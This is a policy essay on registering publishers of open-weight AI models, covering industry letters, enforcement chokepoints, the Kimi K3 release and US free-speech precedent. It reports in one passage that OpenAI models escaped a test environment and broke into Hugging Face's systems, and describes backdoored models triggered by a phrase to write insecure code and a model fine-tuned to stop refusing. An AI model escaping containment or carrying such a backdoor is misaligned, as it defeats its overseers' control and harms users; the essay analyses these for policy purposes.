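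Until somebody runs such a test, any figure for the possible loss is only an illustration. If registration drove away one in ten individual publishers, and their models were of average popularity, users would need another source for about 4% of downloads in the top group. Repackagers would replace some of that within days. The total would not show the more serious losses, such as a model with a few hundred users and no substitute.

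### The open letter and the interests behind it

The best-known defence of open weights in 2026 is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter to US policymakers dated July 24. It began with 25 signatories, and by August 3 Microsoft counted more than 270. The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also want targeted rules against unlawful extraction from closed models instead of general restrictions on distillation.

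They make their case mainly on economic grounds. Open weights let a business run a cheap specialised model for routine work, keep its data on its own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier. They also argue that open models help defenders. The letter never mentions registration, and none of the economic benefits depends on the publisher being unnamed, since a company that downloads a model gets the same model whether or not its developer has registered. These are strong arguments against a ban, and against a licence that an authority could withhold, but they apply to registration only if it drives publishers away.

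The signatories also concede their opponents' main point, that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made much the same observation in arguing that open-weight models are harder to keep safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The two camps disagree about what the government should do before a release.

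Many signatories would gain from more open models. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* points out that Nvidia sells the hardware that runs them, that Meta and Mistral publish them, and that the venture capital firms on the list fund startups that can't afford the best closed models. AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open weight AI* makes a similar point about IBM and Dell, which can sell more computing and services no matter which lab built the model.

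The companies missing from the first version of the letter had interests too. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the closed-model leaders with the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed within days, while Anthropic stayed off the list. The two signatures may show that commercial interest predicts less than it seems to, or that signing committed the companies to little, since the letter opposes no particular bill.

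Amodei replied on July 27 that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights, and described models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He proposed tighter export controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Like the signatories, he argued about what models can do. Hardly anyone in the July dispute argued about who publishes them, so neither side's position settles whether publishers should register.

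A commercial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and some publishers with nothing to sell hold the same view. When the US government asked for comments in 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases its own models, warned that restrictions on open weights would be costly and bring comparatively little benefit, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. EleutherAI also signed the 2026 letter. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones at home and hand leadership in open models to other countries. A registration rule would have that effect if it applied to published weights but not to equally capable hosted models. New York avoids the problem by registering large developers of both.

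### The software industry's position in December

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, has taken a more detailed position than the letter. On December 2, 2026, it urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models and said that businesses in many industries benefit from them, partly through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). It had explained its reasons in August in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), where its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, asks governments to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release". On this view, legal responsibility should depend on how an organisation deploys and governs a system, not on whether the underlying model has open weights.

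The principle of holding people responsible for their conduct works well for a bank that uses a model badly, but it is harder to apply to publishers, because uploading a model can itself be the harmful conduct. Someone who hides malicious behaviour in a model and posts it under a trusted name can be held responsible only if somebody can find them. Espinel partly acknowledges this by asking the government for practical guidance on where open models come from and how to check that nobody has altered them.

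In July, BSA told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would accept its own list of targeted transparency requirements and narrow safeguards for frontier models that pose national-security risks, alongside a single national standard that would override state laws. That could end the New York and Illinois registers while allowing a federal rule for the same few companies. BSA's members include OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'*, and both companies sell hosted models and publish weights.

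### The case for knowing who publishes

Suppose somebody trains an image model on a woman's holiday photographs and publishes it so that others can make sexual pictures of her. Hugging Face can delete the model without knowing who uploaded it, but she needs to know who did if she wants damages or a court order that stops the same person from uploading it again. She could ask a court to make the platform disclose what it holds, but that may be only an email address. A register would identify the uploader so that she could sue. Victims already face this problem, because users have moved models of real people from Civitai to Hugging Face.

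Registration helps less when the publisher did nothing wrong. If a fraudster clones a voice with an open speech model and calls the victim's bank, the register identifies the model's developer but not the fraudster, who only downloaded it. Supporters of registration could reply that a publisher who ignored obvious risks should share the blame, and that no court will consider the question without a name. That is a fair reply, but making publishers share the blame would also give cautious people more reason to stop publishing.

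Tampered models are another reason to record publishers' identities. A publisher can train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears and then, for example, write insecure code. Comparing a copy's files with the original won't reveal this, since honest compressed copies usually differ from the original too. With a register, an investigator who found one bad copy could ask its publisher where the weights came from and work back through the chain. The investigator could also warn a publisher who had unknowingly passed on a tampered model.

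A malicious publisher is unlikely to register truthfully, judging by the fraudulent accounts behind the distillation campaigns, so the register would work best on publishers who made mistakes. Investigators could also do much of the tracing without legal names. If platforms required every uploader to state which model they started from and to sign their files, investigators could follow a chain of pseudonymous accounts. The download study would also have had better data. The legal name matters at the last step, when someone has to pay compensation or answer a charge.

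Some supporters want more than accountability. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* presents arguments that restricting weights could make biological weapons harder to obtain and limit what countries of concern can build on American models. Registration on its own would do little about these harms, which are the most serious in the debate. At most, fear of being traced might make a publisher test a model more carefully.

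### Confidential registration

A confidential register would reduce the burden on publishers while keeping most of the benefit to victims. Publishers could still use pseudonyms in public and upload the same day. The woman in the example would have to persuade a court that she had a case before the authority disclosed the publisher's name.

This would address most of the reasons for anonymity listed earlier, but not fear of the state, since a later government could change the terms. A single list of several hundred thousand names would also attract hackers, and a leak would expose everyone on it. In the United States, such a rule might also violate the constitutional right to publish anonymously.

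Hosting platforms could hold the names instead. Each would verify its own publishers and disclose an identity only under a court order, so no single official would have the whole list. Platforms already deal with uploaders, and victims usually complain to them first. But companies such as Hugging Face would then have copies of many more people's passports, and might keep them for longer than a court would need.

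Among rules that cover everybody, only some version of this has benefits that plausibly exceed its drawbacks. A public register would expose several hundred thousand people in order to help in far fewer cases, many of which involve someone who would have lied on the form. The balance is different for the ten to fifty developers of the largest models, who are already publicly known and can afford the paperwork. Registering them would hinder open publishing very little.

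## Whether a registration rule could be enforced

If someone trains a model on a woman's photographs, a confidential register can help her only if it lists whoever uploaded the model. Sceptics doubt that it would, because publishers may live in countries where the authority has no power, and those with the most to hide will not register or will use a false name. They add that an authority that finds an unregistered model cannot get rid of it, because anyone can copy the weights without limit. They conclude that the rule would burden honest publishers without reaching the others.

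### Copying, distance and concealment

The premise about copying is almost exactly true. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight models, says that developers cannot recall a model after release. A model's size slows copying only a little. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, takes about three and a half hours to download over a gigabit connection and about a day and a half at 100 megabits per second.

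Copying interferes with recalling a model more than with registering its publisher. Copies don't change who first released the model, but they add to the authority's work, because everyone who uploads one would have to register too.

A US registration rule would be easier to enforce against foreign companies that sell to Americans, because they have customers and contracts in the United States to lose. Similar leverage lets the EU require foreign developers of the largest models to appoint a local representative. A hobbyist abroad has no such business at stake, and American prosecutors are unlikely to pursue one for failing to register. But many foreign hobbyists upload their models to Hugging Face, an American company subject to US law.

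A publisher's own government has more power to enforce a registration rule. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, including AI models, to its export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters must register any export of these technologies in advance while the ministry finishes the list, which no earlier revision required. The duty applies when a company sells or licenses the technology abroad, or comes under foreign control. It is less clear whether releasing weights under an open licence counts as an export. If it does, Chinese laboratories will have to register their releases with an authority that can easily punish them, though Beijing has no obvious reason to share the register with Washington.

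Any rule that requires people to identify themselves has to deal with people who hide. How much they weaken a registration rule depends on what happens to unregistered models. If those models stay online as easily as any others, only conscientious publishers will register. If platforms and cloud firms refuse to host them, publishers who hide lose the most convenient ways to reach users, even if they are never identified. Some will try false identities, as the operators of fraudulent Claude accounts did.

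Enforcement depends on finding someone who can refuse an unregistered model. Khawam (2026) reaches a similar view about export controls in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, arguing that they can still work on open weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

### Four points of control

**The publisher.** Fines work against a company with revenue or staff in the regulator's jurisdiction. The US Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts the company's access to American technology. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June 2026. US government evaluators judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

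The listing may slow Zhipu's next model by making chips harder to buy, but it did not stop Americans from using its published model GLM-5.2. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the safeguards on leading closed models stopped Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events.

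Export controls on weights are poorly suited to open-weight models. To comply, a publisher would have to check the nationality of everyone who downloads a model, and an essay in Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access. Even the control on weights that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025 covered only advanced closed models.

Controls that apply before training finishes have better prospects of being enforced. On November 16, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips that requires overseas data centres serving companies from countries such as China and Russia to identify their end users, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips had appeared free to rent time on them in nearby countries, as National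 Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. The rule applies customer verification to data centres instead of model providers, and it can reveal a large training run before there are any weights to publish. It would hardly affect somebody who adapts an existing model on eight chips.

A hosting platform can refuse an upload, delete a model and close an account, and the government can fine a platform that does none of these. Checking whether an uploader has registered is much simpler than judging whether a model is dangerous. The main weakness of enforcing the rule through platforms is that publishers can release their models elsewhere.

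Just holding Kimi K3 in memory takes about 20 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most people will use it through a cloud company that runs it for them. A law could forbid that company to serve an unregistered model. The company knows which models it sells and has assets it could lose if it broke the law.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two precedents for restricting foreign technology under a US Commerce Department programme that protects supply chains for information technology. In June 2024 Commerce prohibited the antivirus products of the Russian company Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it barred a whole category of technology for internet-connected cars if the supplier was under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Commerce could use either approach to ban the hosting of particular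 models. But a customer who rents bare machines and loads the model files privately need not tell the cloud firm what is running on them.

Businesses that use the models are easy to punish because they have legal names, auditors and contracts. They also have good reasons to resist. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said that running models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi had cut the company's AI spending nearly in half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*.

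The sanction Congress has come closest to adopting is the loss of government business. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals pending in October. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern" or software that relies on those models. A section of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba. It would also bar "derivative models", which are substantially derived from a restricted model by further training, distillation, compression or merging.

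The hard part of enforcement is knowing which models a rule covers. Tom's Hardware points out that companies blend a Chinese model with their own data until its origin is unclear, and can run the result offline, where regulators cannot see it. A contractor who buys finished software may not know which model it contains. A register of the model each derivative started from would help that contractor more than a register of publishers' legal names.

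### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights on July 27. Within eight days, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, had publicly accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", Uren reports. The US government knew the publisher and the release date and had a complaint against the company, but the weights still came out on July 27.

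A registration rule would have told officials very little more, because they already knew Moonshot's name. Moonshot has every reason to be easy to contact, since it needs large sellers of access to come to it for an agreement. It had also given eleven days' notice without any legal duty to do so. A rule requiring a representative in the United States would have provided someone to receive legal papers, which is a small gain.

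The registers that Hadfield and her colleagues proposed would have gone further by requiring developers to describe their training data. Moonshot would then have had to disclose any distillation or risk a penalty for a false entry. Officials would still have needed evidence that the entry was false and a way to collect the penalty from a company in China. An admission of distillation would not have explained the model's strength either. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted that distillation could account for Kimi K3's performance, although OpenAI would seem to benefit from an accusation of distillation.

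Moonshot would probably have complied with a simple registration rule, because it wants American customers and the form would take little effort. The rule would have been easy to enforce against the company but nearly useless. A licence requirement would have had more effect, because officials could have refused the licence, and Hugging Face would then have had to keep the files off its site. Moonshot could still have published them from a server in China, and only a ban on use would have kept American companies from running them.

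Officials considered several stronger measures in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that colleagues who did not want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all of them, and that Kimi K3 revived the push.

| Measure | Point of control | What it would do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Chinese laboratories to the Entity List | Publisher | Restrict the laboratories' purchases of American technology | Weights already published stay available |
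| Advisory from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office | Business users | Discourage companies from using Chinese models | No penalty for ignoring it |
| Executive order on hosting | Cloud firms | Allow hosting only if the firm guarantees security and accepts liability for breaches | Companies running a model privately may fall outside it |
| Supply-chain rules | Probably cloud firms and other suppliers | Restrict Chinese open models, for example by barring firms from hosting them | Private, offline use is hard to detect |

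The order on hosting might have worked almost as a ban, because a company is unlikely to guarantee the security of a model it has not tested and pay for any breach. According to Just Security, Microsoft's documentation says that models it does not sell directly, which include the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

An Entity List designation directly restricts what a listed company can buy, as Zhipu's case showed. It does not directly cut off US access to the laboratories, although Axios describes it as effectively doing so, and it would have done less than some officials seem to have hoped. It could still frighten American customers away, and one of Axios' sources expected threats of this kind, combined with procurement rules and public pressure, to last longer than a ban.

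Zhou found that the government had not listed any Chinese laboratory over distillation by mid-October. On November 23 Commerce moved to list a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, along with companies tied to Megaspeed, a firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* quotes Alibaba's reply that the listing was an error and that the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips.

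In all these measures, officials already know the publisher's name, so a register would not have made any of them easier. The voluntary review of frontier models did not help either. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after release.

### A pseudonymous copy on an American platform

Suppose somebody using the name nightheron7 downloads an open-weight model, trains it to stop refusing requests, and uploads the result to Hugging Face from an account opened with a throwaway email address. Officials know who Moonshot is but have trouble reaching it, whereas they have no idea who this person is. But Hugging Face, an American company, has the files on its servers and can delete them and close the account.

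A platform required to verify publishers would have asked nightheron7 for identification before the upload. If nightheron7 had answered honestly, a victim or an investigator would have had someone to contact. If not, nightheron7 could have submitted a false document, given up, or published elsewhere. Registration would help far more here than for Kimi K3, provided that keeping a model off the main platforms reduces its use.

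There is little evidence on whether a registration rule could be enforced. Copies of Microsoft's WizardLM 2 and VibeVoice stayed in circulation after the company withdrew them, and the models of real people that Civitai banned reappeared on Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware notes that popular open weights also circulate through mirrors (duplicate copies on other sites) and torrents. These cases show that a model in demand can remain available or reappear after removal, but not how often this happens or how much removal reduces use. They probably make the problem look worse than it is, because reporters are more likely to notice a model that many people want.

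A removed model can return only if somebody already has the files and cares enough to post them. Most models on Hugging Face get few downloads, so few people would be able to restore many of the models that are removed. Deleting a model an hour after its release leaves fewer copies than deleting it after a month, though even a few hours can be too long, as with WizardLM 2. A restored copy also loses its old address, the links to it, and the publisher's reputation. Casual users may never find it or trust it, but somebody who badly wants a model without safeguards will keep looking.

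Hugging Face could try to block re-uploads by keeping a digital fingerprint of each deleted file and refusing any exact match. This would be easy to evade, because changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint. It would also miss most freshly compressed copies.

Registration would spare the platform this search, because it would only need to check whether the uploader had registered. After a ban, nightheron7 would need another identity that passed the check to upload again. This is the best practical argument for enforcing registration through platforms, but the argument weakens once a rival platform abroad accepts anonymous uploads and is just as easy to use.

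The platform would also have to guard the identity documents. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, it had to work out which credentials the attackers had accessed. If it had been storing copies of several hundred thousand passports, the breach could have exposed the publishers that a confidential register is supposed to protect.

### Google's identity rule for Android developers

Google now runs a similar scheme for phone apps. For an app to install normally on a certified Android phone, its developer must register it and prove their identity, even if the app never appears in Google's store. Developers supply their name, address, email address, phone number and a copy of their ID, according to Techzine's *Google to require registration for Android developers, starting in September* (2026).

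Google can enforce the rule because it controls how apps are installed. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) explains that a system service on the phone checks whether a verified developer has registered the app. If not, the user must install it from a computer with a developers' tool called ADB, or use what Google calls the advanced flow, which requires changing certain settings, waiting 24 hours and restarting the phone. The delay protects against scams, since a fraudster on the telephone cannot easily keep a victim under pressure for a whole day.

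Google opened Android developer verification to all developers in March 2026. It had planned to apply the rule on September 30 to apps on certified phones in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but said the day before that protections would begin with participating stores. Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) reports that seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, will apply the rule worldwide from January 2027. The rule will extend to every other source over the following months. Developers have registered millions of apps, which Google says account for over 99% of installs.

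That figure shows that the rule will not trouble most users, but not that it works, since malware could easily be concentrated in the remaining 1%. Google justifies the scheme with its own finding of over 90 times more malware from sources outside Google Play than on it. But Google also reviews the apps in its store, so the gap does not measure what an identity check achieves by itself. F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, points out that malicious apps have repeatedly turned up in Google Play, according to heise's *F-Droid*. Google has verified developers on Google Play since 2023.

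F-Droid objects mainly on practical grounds, saying it cannot make volunteers register with Google. It also refuses to register their apps itself, because claiming an app's unique identifier would take exclusive distribution rights away from the author. It predicts that the rule will end the project in its present form. The rule has not yet reached stores like F-Droid, so this prediction is untested.

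The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, is more worried about who will be able to see developers' names. Some developers do not use the name on their government ID. Others make tools that governments dislike, such as VPN apps for dissidents or apps for reporting misconduct by US immigration agents, and would have to trust Google to resist a demand for their details. EFF also expects the scheme to strengthen Google against rival app stores.

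Google has since addressed some of this. In August it launched free accounts for students and hobbyists that require no government ID, and it later raised the limit on sharing an app from 20 devices to 50. That is enough for a student sharing an app with classmates, but not for a volunteer whose app has thousands of users or a dissident whose tool needs to spread widely.

From January, the rollout should provide the evidence missing from the debate over open weights. Researchers could count how many independent developers keep updating their apps and how many stop when the rule starts to apply to their store. App developers differ from people who publish models, but they are a closer match than any group studied so far.

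No company controls the use of weights as Google controls apps on certified Android devices. A weights file is a long list of numbers that many programs can load. Several of the most popular programs are open-source, so a user could delete any check their developers added. Nobody certifies the computers that run the weights, and their chips have no practical way to check whether the weights are registered. Even Google's rule does not apply to uncertified devices, such as Amazon's Fire tablets and some Huawei phones.

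Users would also respond differently to the two checks. Android's check protects phone owners from deceptive developers, and most owners are glad when it blocks an app that might steal their passwords. Somebody who downloads nightheron7's model wants a model that does not refuse requests, and would switch off any check that got in the way.

Tampered weights are the exception, because a bank that installs a model with a hidden backdoor is a victim, like the phone owner. The bank could set its servers to load only files signed by publishers whose identity someone has verified. This would not require a law, and publishers who wanted to stay anonymous could still publish for everyone else.

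## Legal precedent on registering before publishing

A registration rule might fail in court even if platforms could enforce it. In the United States, opponents would rely on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from government interference. No appeals court has decided whether publishing model weights is speech. The nearest precedent comes from the 1990s, when two academics wanted to publish encryption code without government permission.

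### Encryption code

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide from American intelligence, so it required a licence to export encryption software. From 1996 it also treated posting the software online as an export if people abroad could access it.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a mathematical paper, two short programs and, later, plain English instructions. According to the Ninth Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), he asked the State Department whether he could publish them. Officials classed Snuffle as a munition and said he needed a licence for all three versions. After a long and fruitless exchange of letters,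 he sued.

Two of the three judges sided with Bernstein. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, which people can read, to state ideas precisely and let others test them, much as mathematicians use equations. They rejected the argument that code loses its protection because it can also control a computer. They gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs.

The judges found that the code was expression, then rejected the licence system because it gave officials too much freedom. Officials could refuse any export they considered inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific standard to limit them. They had 90 days to decide or to refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and rejected applicants could not go to court. The judges compared this with *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-censorship case in which the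 Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge.

Judge Nelson dissented, calling encryption source code a building tool. He wrote that academics might exchange it to explain their ideas, but most people want it to encrypt messages.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew its 1999 opinion in Bernstein's favor so that it could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein then argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. In 2003 a judge ruled that he lacked standing, meaning that the rules did not harm him enough to let him sue. The withdrawn opinion binds no court, although judges still discuss it.

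Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show students how computers work. He needed a licence to export them to almost any destination, according to Fromer's *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech* (2001). Under the rules described in the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook, but he needed a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained the restricted code.

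The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, just as musicians use a score that most people cannot read. In its view, the code's practical function could help the government justify a restriction. The court indicated that the right test was intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction serves an important interest and addresses a real harm. It did not apply that test to the licence requirement. Because the rules had changed, it sent the case back to a lower court to consider Junger's challenge to the new ones.

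### Notification by email

Under the new rules of January 2000, a person could publish most encryption source code without a licence after emailing the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency. The email had to include either a copy of the code or its internet address. The publisher did not need approval and could upload the code immediately. A publisher who gave an address had to write again if the address changed, but not if only the code changed.

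The rule did not require a legal name, so a programmer could comply by writing from a pseudonymous account about a pseudonymous web page. The government learned what code existed and where to find it, but not necessarily who had written it.

In March 2021 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, stopped requiring people to email it and the NSA when they publish code that uses standard cryptography, which covers most ordinary software. They must still notify both agencies if the code uses a method that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published, such as their own private cipher.

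An equivalent rule for weights would require an email with a link to the repository, which even a hobbyist could send easily. Twenty years of encryption emails show that such a rule is workable, but not that it is constitutional, because Bernstein's final challenge ended before any court ruled on the new rules. The 2021 change suggests that officials had little use for most of the emails.

### Published material and export control

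The US Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover published technology and software, so nobody needs a licence to send them abroad. Section 734.7 treats technology and software as published once they are available to the public without restrictions on passing them on. This can include material in libraries, openly sold magazines and public websites.

A model that anyone can download and republish fits this description, but one a laboratory shares only with approved researchers does not. A gated model is harder to classify, especially if its licence forbids users to pass on the files, which looks like a restriction on further dissemination.

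The exclusion has two exceptions that bear on weights. Some published encryption software remains controlled until its publisher sends the email. Since 2020, files for making a gun have also remained controlled when someone posts them online in a form ready for a 3D printer or similar machine. Commerce wrote both exceptions into the regulations, so it could try to write another for weights. A publisher would then have a direct reason to bring a First Amendment case.

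In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first export control on model weights and exempted open weights. The control covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one. It also exempted models built from published weights, unless the additional training exceeded 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the original training, whichever was larger. BIS said the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it was rescinding the control.

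The exclusion means the regulations can be stricter about sharing weights privately than about publishing them. Suppose an American laboratory sends the weights of an unpublished model to an engineer in Toronto. This is an export in the ordinary sense, because a file has crossed the border. The Harvard Law Review essay on Fable 5 concludes that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology, but letting them send prompts probably is not. Since BIS no longer enforces the weights control, the laboratory would usually need a licence only for certain destinations, recipients or uses, or after a letter like the one Anthropic received in June. If the laboratory instead puts the same file on a public website, section 734.7 can take it outside the regulations entirely.

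A private transfer to one engineer can therefore face stricter rules than a public release. This makes little sense as a way to keep a dangerous model from foreign adversaries. It makes more sense as a way to protect public knowledge, since the exclusion for published information reflects the First Amendment's concern for free access to information. The exclusion also spares the government from trying to control what anyone can already copy.

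### Speaking without a name or a permit

The Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down laws that made people identify themselves before they spoke. In 1943 R. J. Thomas, the president of the United Automobile Workers, travelled to Texas to address oil workers. The state required paid union organisers to register and carry a card before they recruited members, and officials had to issue the card to anyone who filed the right details. Thomas spoke without one and invited his listeners to join a union, and a court sentenced him to three days in jail and a $100 fine.

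In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945) the Supreme Court reversed the punishment by five votes to four, holding that a state cannot require someone to register before giving a public speech in support of a lawful movement. The ruling weakens the argument that a register is constitutional as long as officials must accept every complete form. But the Court added that a state may impose reasonable registration or identification requirements on a speaker who also collects money.

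In *Talley v. California* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ban on handbills that did not show the names and addresses of the people who had produced and distributed them. Talley had handed out leaflets calling for a boycott of businesses whose suppliers would not offer equal jobs to Black, Mexican and Asian workers. The city argued that names would help it trace fraud, false advertising and libel, but the Court rejected the ban because it covered every handbill, including those unrelated to these harms. The justices also observed that persecuted groups have often depended on anonymous publishing.

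Margaret McIntyre distributed leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some signed only by "concerned parents and tax payers", and the state's election commission fined her $100. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the fine in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). It held that freedom of speech includes an author's decision to remain anonymous, and that Ohio could pursue fraud without making every leafleter give a name. The Court distinguished her case from laws that make campaigns report their spending to an election agency, which it considered less intrusive than requiring an author's name on a leaflet. Supporters of a confidential register can draw on that distinction.

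The village of Stratton, Ohio, required a permit for door-to-door canvassing. The mayor's office issued permits routinely and for free, but applicants had to fill in a form that the public could inspect. Jehovah's Witnesses sued, and in *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002) the Supreme Court ruled for them by eight votes to one. The Court objected that the ordinance took away canvassers' anonymity, prevented spontaneous conversations, and applied to religious and political causes as well as sales. It suggested that a permit requirement limited to commercial dealings and fundraising might have survived.

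The most useful case on confidential registration is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities raising money in the state to give the attorney general the names of their major donors. The state promised to keep the names secret, but it had mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential filings on its website. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–3. It held that a state must narrowly tailor such a demand to an important interest, even if it does not intend to publish the names. California collected names from tens of thousands of charities every year, and the trial judge had found no concrete case in which collecting them in advance had helped an investigation.

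In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Christopher Lowe to keep publishing investment newsletters after the Securities and Exchange Commission revoked his company's registration as an investment adviser. Lowe had criminal convictions, including one for misusing a client's money. The Court relied on the wording of the statute, which exempted genuine publications that offered the same impersonal advice to every subscriber. Three justices would have ruled that stopping the newsletters violated the First Amendment.

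*Lowe* is a helpful comparison for publishers of open weights. A provider of a hosted model deals with each customer individually, somewhat like an adviser with clients, whereas a publisher of weights releases the same file to everybody. The comparison is limited because Lowe's subscribers read his advice and then decided for themselves, while people who download a model can use it to carry out tasks. Still, it helps explain why American law accepts identity checks on clients more easily than permits for authors.

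### Identity checks on readers

Defenders of identity checks can cite a more recent decision. Texas requires a website to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. Visitors can prove their age with a government ID, and the site may not keep the identifying information. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. It reasoned that a state may keep such material from children, and that this power includes requiring ordinary age checks. The Court held that adults' right to see the material does not include a right to avoid proving their age. It applied intermediate scrutiny because it considered the burden on adults incidental to the restriction on children.

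A government could use similar reasoning to defend identity checks for people who download a dangerous model, but it would first have to show that it could lawfully keep the model from some of them. If it could keep a model that gives expert help with biological weapons from people with no legitimate use for it, checking everyone else's identity might count as incidental. The argument would not work for a model that transcribes te reo Māori, because the state has no power to keep that model from anyone.

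*Paxton* gives less support to checks on publishers. Under the Texas law, a site can confirm a reader's age without keeping a record, whereas a register keeps a publisher's name so that the publisher can be found later. The Court also did not overrule *McIntyre* or *Watchtower*. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) weighs against checks on readers of political material. In that case, the Court struck down a law that required Americans to tell the post office in writing if they wanted to receive communist propaganda from abroad.

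### Gun files and the Third Circuit's test

All these cases assume that somebody is speaking. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, has forced the courts to ask when computer code counts as speech. It offers digital designs for guns and gun parts, including a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. In 2013 the State Department ordered it to take down its files under arms-export rules. The company sued, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute (Certpool, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*). The department settled in 2018.

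The settlement did not end the litigation. New Jersey's attorney general sent Defense Distributed a cease-and-desist letter the same year, as the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts. The state then made it a crime to distribute 3D-printer code for guns or gun parts to anyone in New Jersey who is not a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed challenged the law, and it now screens visitors to its website and refuses files to unlicensed people in New Jersey and to anyone outside the United States.

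In the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), three judges unanimously ruled against the company on February 12. They agreed that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but held that nobody can assume it does, because all code is functional. Code with no expressive purpose, use or intent falls outside the First Amendment altogether. To decide whether a particular use of code is covered, a court must look at five things:

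- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what
- the purpose for which the code operates
- what, if anything, it communicates

The judges rejected *Junger*'s comparison with a musical score. They reasoned that playing music is always expressive, while code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. They borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a bank robbery, which could teach an observer how to rob a bank but is not speech. They also compared code to an aeronautical chart, which courts have treated as a technical product even though it contains information. In their view, a rule that protected all code would make it hard to outlaw viruses and ransomware.

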